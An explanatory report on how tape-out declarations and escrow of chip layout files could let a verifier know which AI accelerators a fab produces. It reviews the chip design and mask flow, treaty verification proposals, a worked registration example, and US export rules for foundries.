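# Tape-out declaration and design-file escrow for verifying what chips a fab produces

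## What does a chip designer hand over at tape-out?

Tape-out is when a chip designer sends a finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Under tape-out declaration, the designer would register each design with a verifier, a national, international or neutral body that receives and checks the declarations. Under design-file escrow, the designer would also deposit the design file or a commitment to it (a short cryptographic value that fixes the file's content without revealing it). The verifier could use the deposit only under agreed conditions, for instance to compare it with finished chips.

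Tape-out declaration and design-file escrow are meant to show what a fab, one of a foundry's plants, is producing. A government or treaty body that wants to count or limit AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, cannot do so by watching the fab's machines, because the same machines also make phone chips. No known treaty contains such a scheme, and its parts are described across several papers.

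A town's building office works similarly. A builder makes a declaration by filing a form that says a two-storey house will go up on a certain plot. If the builder also leaves the full drawings at the office, that is a deposit. If the drawings go to a notary in a sealed envelope, to be opened only in a dispute, the deposit is in escrow. A declaration is correct if the house has two storeys, and the town's declarations are complete if every house has a form. An official can test correctness by comparing a form with its house, but someone has to search the town to find undeclared houses, because they don't appear on any form.

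### From circuit description to layout file

At tape-out, the designer sends the foundry a layout file. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps for producing it. Engineers write a specification, then describe the circuit in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software turns that code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software places each block on the silicon, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. The design must then pass final checks on timing, power and geometry before the designer sends the file.

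*Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, describes the layout file as "a large database of polygons". Together, the polygons describe every layer of the chip. Designers mostly exchange the file in GDSII format or the newer OASIS. The foundry can manufacture from the polygons alone, so the designer can keep the code and the netlist, where an engineer could most easily read what the chip does. A verifier who received only what the foundry receives would have to work that out from the polygons.

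The designer does not draw all of those shapes. The foundry supplies a process design kit, the confidential rules and models needed to lay out a chip for its process. Much of the logic consists of standard cells, small ready-drawn circuits such as inverters, which the designer places many times. These cells come from the foundry in the design flow described in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), but usually from outside suppliers or specialised design groups according to *The three critical data validation points in a design flow* (Paris, 2018). Memories and other larger blocks can also come from outside. A licensed block delivered as finished layout is called hard IP, and its supplier guarantees it only for a particular foundry's process.

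While the designer's software is arranging the chip, it works with a mere outline of each hard block: its footprint, the names and positions of its pins, and the areas that wires must avoid. The full geometry has to replace the outline before anyone can make masks. In Paris's account it is already in the file that goes to the foundry. Bloom and colleagues describe the same merging without settling who does it, and nothing in the file formats stops a foundry from filling the gap itself after the file arrives. The designer would then hand over a layout with empty places in it, and would never have held the complete geometry of its own chip. (Whether the block's owner would agree to a deposit is a separate problem.)

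Paris also warns that an outdated version of a block can end up in the final file and still pass the standard checks. So a designer could file an incorrect declaration in good faith.

The word "designer" can cover more than one firm. OpenAI (2026) presents Jalapeño, its first AI accelerator, as its own design, with silicon implementation by the chip company Broadcom. A rule that required "the designer" to declare would have to specify which of the two firms signs the declaration.

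The date of tape-out can be just as unclear. Elon Musk wrote in April 2026 that Tesla had taped out its AI5 chip for self-driving systems to both Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. In July a Samsung engineer announced that the Samsung version had reached tape-out, and in between Samsung had been fitting the design to its own process, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (2026). Musk explained that the two versions differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". AI5 therefore has two layouts, although Tesla regards it as one chip, and a register that identified designs by their files would need two entries for it. The rules would also have to define tape-out more tightly than the industry does, since the term was used here for two events about three months apart.

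### From layout file to masks

A foundry prints chips from masks, patterned plates that each carry the shapes for one printing step. It first converts the designer's layout file into mask shapes, a process called mask data preparation.

Bloom and colleagues describe foundry staff adding, removing and altering polygons to suit the limits of the process. Software then combines layers using Boolean operations (for example, keeping what is in layer A or layer B but not in C), which can produce mask layers that the designer never drew. The chip's features are smaller than the light can cleanly print, so the software next applies optical proximity correction, which distorts the shapes on the mask so that the intended shapes print on the chip. Finally, the software "fractures" the result into simple polygons that a mask-writing machine can handle. By then the file also contains barcodes and mask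 identifiers, and Al Shaikh and colleagues note that it is often several times larger than the original GDSII.

They describe the mask shop that receives these data as typically outside the foundry, but that may not hold for the most advanced chips, which need masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics said many users of EUV masks have their own mask shops. A company with its own mask shop doesn't have to send the mask data outside.

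"The design file" can thus mean any of four things:

| Version | Who holds it | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's layout | Designer, then foundry | Licensed blocks may be outlines only |
| Merged layout | Foundry, and the designer if it did the merging | Full geometry of every block |
| Corrected layout | Foundry or its mask-preparation team | Layers combined, shapes altered for process and optics |
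| Mask-writer data | Mask-preparation team and mask shop | Simple polygons in another format and scale, with identifiers added |

These differences matter for escrow because a cryptographic commitment matches exactly one file, and moving a single polygon changes the commitment completely. A commitment to the merged layout will not match the mask-writer data even when everyone has behaved honestly, so someone has to show that the mask-writer data was derived from the merged layout.

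Chip companies already do a version of this for their own protection. Design & Reuse's *Mebes Data Verification*, by three engineers at the chipmaker Freescale, describes a flow in which the mask-preparation team builds nothing until the designer has checked and approved the mask data (MEBES is a format for such data). One reason for the check is that the mask team may pick up the wrong version when a designer has released the same file several times. The designer repeats the Boolean operations on its own layout, using recipes from the mask team, and then subtracts the result from the mask data. Only the small optical corrections should remain. Software then shrinks every remaining shape by a set amount and grows it back, which removes the corrections, and anything left is a real discrepancy.

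A verifier could use the same procedure, but would need the foundry's recipes, which are also confidential. The procedure also assumes that the corrections are much smaller than anything the designer drew. The panel in *Disruptive Changes Ahead* expects mask makers to continue shifting to curved shapes that software computes from the desired print, and it is doubtful that the subtraction would still work cleanly on such masks.

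Bloom and colleagues propose a different link between the versions. Secure hardware on the foundry's workstations would log and sign every edit, so that the designer could follow the chain from its own file to the mask. They trust the fab's owner and guard only against rogue employees, so their scheme is much less useful to a verifier who suspects the foundry itself. A foundry does have the opportunity to tamper with a design. Dorschel and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the foundry's file storage or submission portal could swap cells in a layout before it reaches the masks.

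### What an inspector on the fab floor would learn

Once the masks are ready, the plant starts on blank wafers. It grows an oxide layer, prints a pattern through a mask, etches, implants or deposits material, and repeats the cycle layer by layer. The finished wafers go on to assembly and test, where each chip gets its package. The machines record many readings along the way, which Al Shaikh and colleagues say include temperatures, gas flows, oxide thickness, etching rates and the spin speed of the resist coater. These readings show how well the process is running, but the masks determine whether a wafer carries phone processors or accelerators.

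Customer lists don't show which chips a plant is making either. TechNode (2025), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reported that Apple, MediaTek and Qualcomm, known for phone processors, had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre process, as had AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which design AI accelerators. An inspector who counted every wafer and every drum of chemicals at such a plant would know its total output but very little about the mix of chips.

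### Why ask at tape-out

By tape-out, the designer has stopped changing the design and sends it to a particular plant. Tape-outs are also rare enough that each one could be registered. TSMC says it has received more than 20 customer tape-outs for its 2-nanometre process, with over 70 in the pipeline (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026). A verifier concerned only with the leading processes would therefore handle dozens of designs per process, rather than the millions of chips that an inspector of finished goods would face. Including older processes would add many more designs.

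Masks make the decision expensive to reverse. Aki Fujimura of the software firm D2S recalled in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some sets had more than 100 masks before EUV arrived at around the 7-nanometre generation. The number has since fallen because one EUV exposure can replace two or three with the older light, though he gave no count for today's sets. In *Disruptive Changes Ahead*, the lithographer Harry Levinson passed on an estimate of $10 million to $20 million for a highly complex logic chip's mask set. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* gives a higher figure, "often tens of millions of dollars" at advanced processes, and adds that a mistake discovered after the masks are made almost certainly means another tape-out and months of delay.

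That is enough to rule out casual cheating, in which a company registers one design, makes masks for it as a decoy and secretly orders a second set. It would not stop a government. TechNode reports a price of $30,000 per wafer for the 2-nanometre process, so a $20 million mask set costs as much as about 670 wafers. TSMC was expected to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which would make that less than a day's output. The barrier is even lower on older processes. Progler recalled that a 45-nanometre set cost over a million dollars when that generation was new and costs far less now.

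Finished chips arrive months after tape-out. The Taipei Times (2025), reporting on a training chip that Meta was developing, said a tape-out typically takes three to six months. OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* gives roughly six months to a finished chip, unless the customer pays substantially more for faster work. Jalapeño fits the longer figure. Peddie's *OpenAI's Jalapeño* dates its tape-out to November 2025, and OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, spoke in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* of chips "first coming online" in May 2026. (Ho also described work as starting in November 2025, with the tape-out still to come, so the true interval may be shorter.) OpenAI plans the first deployment by the end of 2026. On Peddie's date, a verifier who received a declaration at tape-out would have had about half a year before the first samples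 and perhaps a year before the chips went into data centres. The verifier could have questioned the designer or asked for a halt before any finished chips existed.

Tape-out does not always happen on a single date, though. Paris describes staged tape-outs, in which the designer releases the lower layers, which form the transistors, so that the fab can start while engineers are still changing the wiring above them. A declaration at the first release would cover a chip whose connections could still change. Designers also revise chips after tape-out. OpenAI's revised version of Jalapeño reportedly delivers up to 25 percent more performance per watt than the original, and a register would have to treat such a revision either as a new design or as an amendment to the old one. Foundries also keep ordering replacement masks for chips already in production, because EUV masks wear out. A new mask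 order need not mean a new design, but the shapes on each replacement could differ from those on file.

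## What has been proposed, and how would a registration scheme run?

Most proposals for verifying international AI agreements begin after tape-out, with wafers in a plant or finished chips. A few would also have inspectors or foundries examine designs. A search of the arXiv preprint server found no proposal to register tape-outs or deposit layout files, though several published ideas could form parts of one.

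### Proposals that start at the fab

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China track every new AI chip from the plant to a declared data centre. Under Article VI, monitoring starts with fabrication and covers the processor, its high-bandwidth memory, and the testing, packaging and assembly that follow. If the coalition's technical body cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to unwritten annexes.

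Their commentary is mixed on whether inspectors could recognise an AI chip. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant. The drafters concede that chips are harder to inspect, because it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip does. Yet they call AI chips "easily differentiated" from smartphone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. That is true of a finished chip that someone has taken apart. But the memory joins the processor only at packaging, and the matrix circuits are visible only in the design or under a microscope, so an inspector looking at half-processed wafers would see neither.

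The draft includes a register, but it lists chips rather than designs. Each government would report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and update the list every 90 days. A new design would not appear in the register until someone had installed chips of that design. One precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, is closer to a tape-out declaration. Its parties gave each other inventories of their capital ships and promised notice when they replaced one.

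*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending inspectors into fabs to find out how many chips each plant makes and of what kind. Floor area and the number of lithography machines put an upper limit on output, and the type of machine shows how advanced the chips could be. Inspectors could also take sample chips, perhaps midway through production, to check that they contain any circuits the agreement requires. The paper doesn't specify what the inspectors would compare the samples with. The only way it lists to evade fab inspections is to hide manufacturing capacity, so it omits the possibility that a declared plant could make an undeclared design on declared machines.

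An appendix to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closer to a declaration. Governments would report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips to an international organisation, along with the machines that make them. Instruments on the machines would record production levels, and inspectors would watch what entered and left the plant. The appendix also calls for "design information verification" at fabs, but this term from nuclear inspections refers to the plan of the building, which inspectors check for secret rooms. Baker says the system is "not a policy suggestion" but is meant to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips.

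Baker also estimates that inspectors would need to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching a serious violation, assuming the world had 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation took between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. A register of designs would have far fewer entries than there are chips, but it could not replace those checks because it would not record whether anyone moved or altered a chip after production.

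### Proposals that look at the design

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors review chip designs only when an agreement requires AI chips to carry governance features, such as circuits that report a chip's location. Inspectors would look for backdoors in the design, then check that a small number of randomly chosen chips match it. A few experts from each country would do this work under strict information security, possibly at several points during the design process. A separate registry would list production facilities. The proposal does not specify which version of the design the experts would receive, or who would keep it between the review and the check on finished chips, a gap that escrow would fill.

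*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes closest to proposing approval of individual designs. It suggests attaching a security processor to each AI chip so that the chip's owner can prove how it is being used. At the plant that makes the security processor, the machines could be locked to a single standard design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other. Independent testers would then examine about one in every thousand finished devices and image some of those in detail to compare them with the expected design.

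Aarne and Petrie calculate that, at that rate, testers would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance for a batch of 100 would be about 10 percent. Both chances would be lower for an alteration that shows up only in imaging, because the testers would image only part of the sample.

Their plan also includes a register of fabs and manufacturing equipment, with random inspections to check that no production line is making unregistered AI-relevant chips. The register does not cover designs, so an inspector would still need a way to recognise an unregistered chip. A lock that permits one design suits only a plant with one product, so a foundry with dozens of customers would need a lock that permits a list of designs, and someone would have to maintain that list.

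Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could verify compliance with limits on AI research, without settling which research they should prohibit. Two of the 28 mechanisms Scher lists would matter if the limits covered research into better AI chips. First, a verifier could work with foundries, which can see much of their customers' designs, to estimate each new chip's performance from the design or by taking a finished chip apart. Second, the verifier could work with the companies that sell chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) and the foundries that issue process design kits to keep these tools away from anyone doing prohibited research. Scher gives each idea a paragraph and warns that some of the 28 may be undesirable. Control over the kits would also help a register. Designers need a kit long before tape-out, so a verifier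 with a list of kit holders would know which companies to expect declarations from.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues for neutral third-party authorities as verifiers and for ways of sharing data that protect privacy. The paper is mainly about detecting whether someone has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It finds that no single technique offers enough protection, and proposes applying the strongest checks to the most critical chips. A register could likewise require less information about a phone processor than about an accelerator. Designers would then have a reason to understate what their chips can do, so the verifier would have to spot-check chips declared under the lighter requirements.

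The chip industry has its own reasons to keep such records. *Silicon Provenance*, from the trade association SEMI, describes using digital signatures and hashes to link design files, manufacturing data and finished chips, so that customers can detect counterfeits and tampering. A verifier could ask for the same records, but a company that keeps them for its customers has no reason to include designs it wants to hide.

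### Who files, and when

The scheme below combines these parts. It takes the declared specifications from Baker, the comparison of designs with sampled chips from Scher and Thiergart, the authorisation before production from Aarne and Petrie, and the tiers from Ilhan and colleagues. The form, the numbering and the rules for revisions do not come from any of these sources. As an example, suppose that a company called Alder has designed an AI accelerator called Tern, which a foundry called Westmark will make on a 5-nanometre process.

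The register has to cover more than AI chips, because otherwise a designer could classify its chip as something else and the verifier would never learn of it. Every design on a covered process would therefore get at least a short entry. The MIRI draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which is one possible boundary for the covered processes. Designs above a set die size, transistor count or performance would also need a design-file deposit, and Tern is well above any likely threshold.

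The company that places the order with the foundry files the declaration and names any other firm that worked on the design. For a chip like OpenAI's Jalapeño, this rule would settle whether OpenAI or Broadcom has to sign. Westmark separately files the customer's name, the process and the plant, so a false entry on any of these points would require both companies to lie. The cross-check is much weaker when a company such as Samsung manufactures a chip it designed itself, because both filings come from the same firm.

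The filing is due by the time the masks are ordered. This avoids arguments about what counts as tape-out, since a company can announce a tape-out whenever it likes but cannot make chips without masks. If Alder released the Tern design in stages, it would file once before Westmark made the masks for the transistor layers and again before Westmark made the masks for the wiring. The deposit would be incomplete until the second filing.

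### What goes on the form

| Field | Entry for Tern | How the verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Alder | Foundry's separate filing |
| Foundry, plant and process | Westmark, Plant 2, 5 nm | Foundry's separate filing; visit to the plant |
| Die size | 600 mm² | Measuring a wafer |
| Transistor count | 60 billion | Estimate from the layout or from images of a chip |
| Peak performance | 700 trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Testing a finished chip |
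| Declared purpose | AI training and inference | No direct measurement |
| Required features | Security block, version 3 | Testing or imaging a chip; reading the layout |
| Commitment | A short value for each layer of the merged layout | Recomputing it from the file |

The fields vary in how much a verifier could rely on them. Die size is easy to check by measuring a wafer. Checking a transistor count takes more work, and companies can count in different ways, so the rules would need a standard method. A US export rule for foundries already uses transistor counts. The declared purpose is a statement of intent, and many chips have several uses.

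Peak performance matters most for deciding whether a chip falls under an AI agreement. The MIRI draft measures it by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. Tern scores 700 × 16, or 11,200, about 0.7 of an H100. However, the score depends on clock speed, which designers often settle only after testing the first samples, so at tape-out Alder could give an estimate at best. The scheme could instead require Alder to declare a ceiling and file again if the finished chip exceeded it.

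### From registration number to masks

The verifier compares Alder's form with Westmark's filing and, if they match, issues the number 417-1-0. The 417 identifies Tern, the 1 identifies the layout for Westmark's process, and the 0 marks the original version. If Alder later adapted Tern for a second foundry, the new layout would be numbered 417-2-0. Tesla's AI5, with its separate Samsung and TSMC layouts, would have one design number and two layout numbers. The verifier issues the number to confirm receipt of a declaration and does not certify that the declaration is correct.

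Before making any masks, Westmark has to confirm that the number is valid, that its copy of the file matches Alder's commitment, and that the process and die size match the form. If Westmark adds the licensed blocks itself, Alder commits to the file it sent, Westmark commits to the merged version, and the verifier records both under the same number. Someone would still have to show that Westmark changed only the places left empty for those blocks.

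The number then goes on the mask order and on the masks, next to the identifiers they already carry. Aarne and Petrie's lock would fit best on the lithography machines, because they load the masks, while an etching machine has no layout to check. A locked lithography machine would not load any mask without a registered number, and Westmark would report how many wafers it had started under each number. The lock would not stop a dishonest foundry from putting Tern's number on a mask for another chip.

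### How revisions are filed

Suppose the first samples of Tern have a wiring fault, and Alder fixes it by changing two upper layers. Westmark needs only two new masks, and Alder files an amendment, 417-1-1, with new commitments for those two layers. The form asks for a commitment for each layer because, with a single commitment for the whole file, the verifier could tell that something had changed but not how much.

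Deciding when a revision becomes a new design is harder. A simple rule would require a new declaration whenever the die size, process, performance ceiling or required features change, and an amendment for any other change. OpenAI's more efficient revision of Jalapeño would probably need only an amendment if its peak performance stayed below the ceiling. That would be acceptable if the verifier only wanted to count chips. It would be a serious gap under an agreement that restricted more efficient chips, as the MIRI draft does, and the form would then need a field for power consumption.

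Westmark could order replacements for worn masks under the existing number, without a new filing from Alder. The mask shop would record each order, and the verifier could compare the number of replacements with the number of wafers the plant had processed. If Westmark adjusted its optical corrections, the mask shapes would change but Alder's layout would not. Westmark would record that change itself.

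### When the verifier could open the deposit

The agreement would have to list the events that allow the verifier to open a deposit. Likely candidates are a sampled chip that doesn't match its form, a mask or wafer without a number, and credible information from an intelligence agency or a whistleblower. The verifier could also open a small share of deposits at random, so that every designer faced some risk of inspection. A designer under suspicion might also ask the verifier to open its deposit to clear its name.

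Who decides to open a file matters at least as much as the list of triggers. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. If the same rule applied to deposits, either government could block the opening of its own companies' files. Triggers that depend on an accusation may also go unused. Scher points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, with no right of refusal, but none ever has. Random openings avoid both problems because they need neither a vote nor an accuser.

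An opening also requires the layout file. If Alder deposited the full layout, the verifier already has it, though it may be encrypted. If Alder deposited only a commitment, the verifier has to ask Alder for the layout, and Alder might refuse or claim to have lost it. The rules would have to treat a missing file as a violation and require the foundry to keep its own copy.

In Tern's case, the verifier tests a few finished chips and finds that the security block behaves like version 2, although the form lists version 3. This mismatch is a trigger, so experts open the part of the layout that contains the block. If they find version 2, the chip matches the deposit and the form was wrong. Alder may have merged an outdated version by mistake, the kind of mix-up Paris warned about, but nobody could tell from the file whether it was deliberate. If the experts find version 3, the chip did not come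 from the deposited layout, and they would investigate Westmark. Without the deposit, the verifier would know that something was wrong but not which company to investigate.

### Counting chips, checking features and banning designs

How much of this scheme a verifier needs depends on the purpose of the agreement. To count AI chips, it needs the performance figure, the die size and the number of wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 90 dies of Tern's size. If 70 percent of them work, 1,000 wafers a month yield 63,000 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. The share of working chips matters a lot because the same wafers would yield 45,000 chips at 50 percent and 81,000 at 90 percent, but foundries guard this figure closely. The verifier could avoid asking for it by assuming that every die works or by counting finished chips by serial number. Either way, it would not need to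 read Tern's layout unless it doubted that the form was correct.

Counting can also tolerate small errors, such as a few hundred chips recorded in the wrong category. Baker's system is designed to detect large numbers of hidden chips, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters below its 16-H100 threshold unmonitored.

Required features allow much less room for error. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to get a powerful AI model out of a controlled system. To check a required feature, the verifier needs the actual geometry of at least part of the chip and needs to know what that geometry does. One version of this task is to determine whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its circuit, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research problem. A standard security block, supplied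 as finished layout for each process, would make the job easier because the verifier could compare the layouts directly. The verifier would still have to establish that the block is connected and that the rest of the chip cannot bypass it, so it could not ignore the other circuits entirely.

To enforce a ban on certain designs, the verifier has to judge Tern's performance before Westmark makes the masks. There is no chip to test at that point, so the verifier has to use Alder's estimate and whatever it can work out from the layout. The register becomes a licensing system, because Alder has to wait for permission and not just for a registration number. Every week of review would delay the product, and companies would press for quick decisions. The verifier would also need a clear limit to apply. The MIRI draft restricts the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips" but sets no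 figure, and leaves its technical body to decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit.

Even a strict licensing system would come too late to stop the research, because Alder's engineers have finished the design by tape-out. Refusing a license would keep Tern out of production, but the engineers would still have what they had learned. To prevent the research, a government would have to act while they were still using the design software, as Scher suggests.

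## What must designers and foundries already declare?

Two kinds of existing law resemble parts of the scheme. A US export rule requires foundries to find out whether the chips they ship are AI chips, but it doesn't require them to collect design files. Laws in most chip-making countries let designers register a layout as intellectual property. Registration includes submitting drawings of the design, but it is voluntary.

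### The presumption that an advanced chip is an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. In January 2025 it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule, after a chip that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo was reportedly found in a Huawei AI processor. The rule applies to foundries and to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips. When one of these companies wants to export a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip meant for data centers. Unless the company rebuts the presumption, it has to follow the licensing rules for such chips. The rule applies to plants in Taiwan and South Korea because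 BIS claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

The definition of a controlled AI chip uses the same performance score as the MIRI draft treaty. A chip is controlled if its score is at least 4,800, or if its score is at least 1,600 and the score divided by the die area is at least 5.92. Tern's score is 11,200, more than twice the 4,800 threshold.

Under the presumption, a foundry must treat a chip as restricted if its designer declares nothing, so nobody has to go looking for missing entries, as they usually would with a register. A tape-out register could use the same default and count every unregistered design on a covered process as an AI accelerator until someone showed otherwise. The default depends on the foundry applying it honestly.

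### Three ways to rebut it

A foundry can rely on a designer's word about a chip if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". The designer supplies a datasheet or another attestation with the chip's performance score and its score per unit of area, and the foundry can ship the chip if both are low enough.

The regulations list approved designers by name. A company applies to BIS to be added, and a group of officials called the End-user Review Committee decides. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the committee weighs the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse of computing power, and its relationships with US and foreign companies.

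Authorized status requires no individual decision. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries friendly to the United States. It must not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and its ultimate parent must not be headquartered in any of those places. It must also agree to give the foundry the information for a customer-vetting form, which the foundry sends to BIS. In both cases BIS judges the company and then trusts the company's description of the chip.

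The other two ways depend on who packages the chip. A foundry that does the packaging itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved OSAT can make the same attestation for the chips it packages. The limit is higher for a package without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to most AI accelerators: 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028.)

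The count covers the whole package because a customer could otherwise order dies just under the limit and have another company join them together. An October 2023 rule treated 50 billion transistors plus high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion could reach the controlled level of performance, as the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) recounts in its comments on the January rule. So the limit has fallen for possible accelerators and will rise for other chips as they grow. If a treaty's main text included a transistor count, the parties would have to amend it every few years.

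### Counting transistors without handing over the layout

The rule allows two methods of counting transistors. The quicker one multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. Suppose that Westmark, Tern's foundry, can fit 130 million. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres then has at most 13 billion transistors, which is under the limit. For Tern, at 600 square millimetres, the method gives 78 billion, although its designer, Alder, declares 60 billion. The method overstates the count because no real design fills the whole die at maximum density, so it can safely clear small dies. On this process, any single die smaller than about 230 square millimetres must be under the limit, whatever its designer declares.

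For borderline cases, the foundry or OSAT can run standard design-verification software on the GDS layout file and count the transistors directly. A chip of 250 square millimetres would fail the quick test with an estimated 32.5 billion transistors, but a direct count might find 24 billion. This is a small version of what a verifier would do with a deposited layout, and it shows that at least one field of a tape-out declaration can come directly from the file. But the company that counts the transistors also wants to ship the chip, and BIS relies on that company's attestation and does not need to receive the file.

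It is also hard to tell what a chip does from its transistor count. A large network-switch chip and an AI accelerator can have the same number of transistors, so the designer has to attest to the chip's performance instead.

### What reaches the government, and when

Foundries report to BIS four times a year on the chips they make for authorized designers, on a schedule given in PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered exports from 31 January, when companies had to start complying, to 30 April. Each later quarterly report is due a month after the quarter ends.

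BIS can therefore learn of a shipment between one and four months after it happened. Since a chip typically takes three to six months from tape-out to finished silicon, the report could arrive anywhere from four to ten months after the designer sent off the layout. That is adequate for spotting a suspicious customer and stopping the next order. A verifier who wanted to prevent the first batch would need to hear much earlier. (A careful foundry will ask its questions before accepting the order, because it would otherwise risk being stuck with wafers it cannot ship, but those answers stay with the foundry.)

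The paperwork is modest. BIS expected the January rule to add 375 license applications a year, and estimated that an application takes about half an hour on average. That can only cover filling in the form, not finding out who the customer is.

### What the chip industry objected to

In comments filed in March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for nearly all of the US industry's revenue, mostly asked for exemptions. Several of the comments reveal problems that a tape-out register would also have.

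It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used to train AI. It offered to limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as direct connections between dies. This condition is sensible because small dies are harmless only if nobody can join them. A register could use the same criteria to decide which designs need a short entry and which need a deposit.

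Multi-project wafers would complicate a register that puts one number on each mask, because the same mask carries several designs. Foundries use these wafers to split the cost of prototypes among several customers, each of whom gets a few hundred dies. The association wanted an exemption or, failing that, a cutoff of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. That cutoff is high for an AI treaty. Tern would be unusually large for a shared wafer, but 600 working Terns would equal about 425 of Nvidia's H100s, and the MIRI draft calls for monitoring any cluster above 16.

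Another complaint was that the OSAT's attestation comes too early. If the designer has neither status, the foundry needs the attestation before it ships the wafers, and so before the OSAT has packaged anything. The OSAT can therefore attest only to what it plans to build, and even for that it needs technical details from the foundry. Tern's declaration has the same problem, because its performance figure is only an estimate when Alder files.

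The association also asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count. These are non-functional transistors that designers add so that etching and polishing act evenly across the chip. BIS's method counts both active and passive transistors and does not mention dummies. Two honest engineers could therefore get different totals from the same file, and the difference would decide whether a chip near the limit needs a license.

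The association also asked BIS to exempt a foundry's own test chips, to approve subsidiaries automatically, and to let only companies that package chips, not those that only test them, become approved OSATs. The federal docket (BIS, 2025) lists 15 comments in all. BIS granted none of the association's requested exemptions in its April 2026 amendment, which only moved a date, and its summary of the larger November 2026 revision does not mention them.

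### What changed in 2026

The January rule made authorized status temporary. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that from 13 April 2026, a designer would also have needed to apply for approved status, and would have lost its authorized status 180 days after applying. An honest designer could have ended up with neither status if the committee took longer than 180 days to decide. Days before the deadline, BIS (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications, even though the system vets only companies and not their designs.

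The due diligence rule survived the change of administration. BIS issued it a day after the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but *BIS Export Controls*, a mid-2026 review by lawyers at Miller & Chevalier, confirms that the due diligence rule remained in effect.

BIS then tightened the presumption with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. The rule deals mainly with data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also removes some of the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in countries that need a license to receive AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) specifies that the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and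 that which ways they lose depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. 이 (2026) wrote in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report for South Korea's Electronic Times, that the purpose is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 also expects Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers to suffer.

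Israeli designers are among the most exposed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorized, so its designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The performance limits for a controlled chip did not change, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and could still revise the details.

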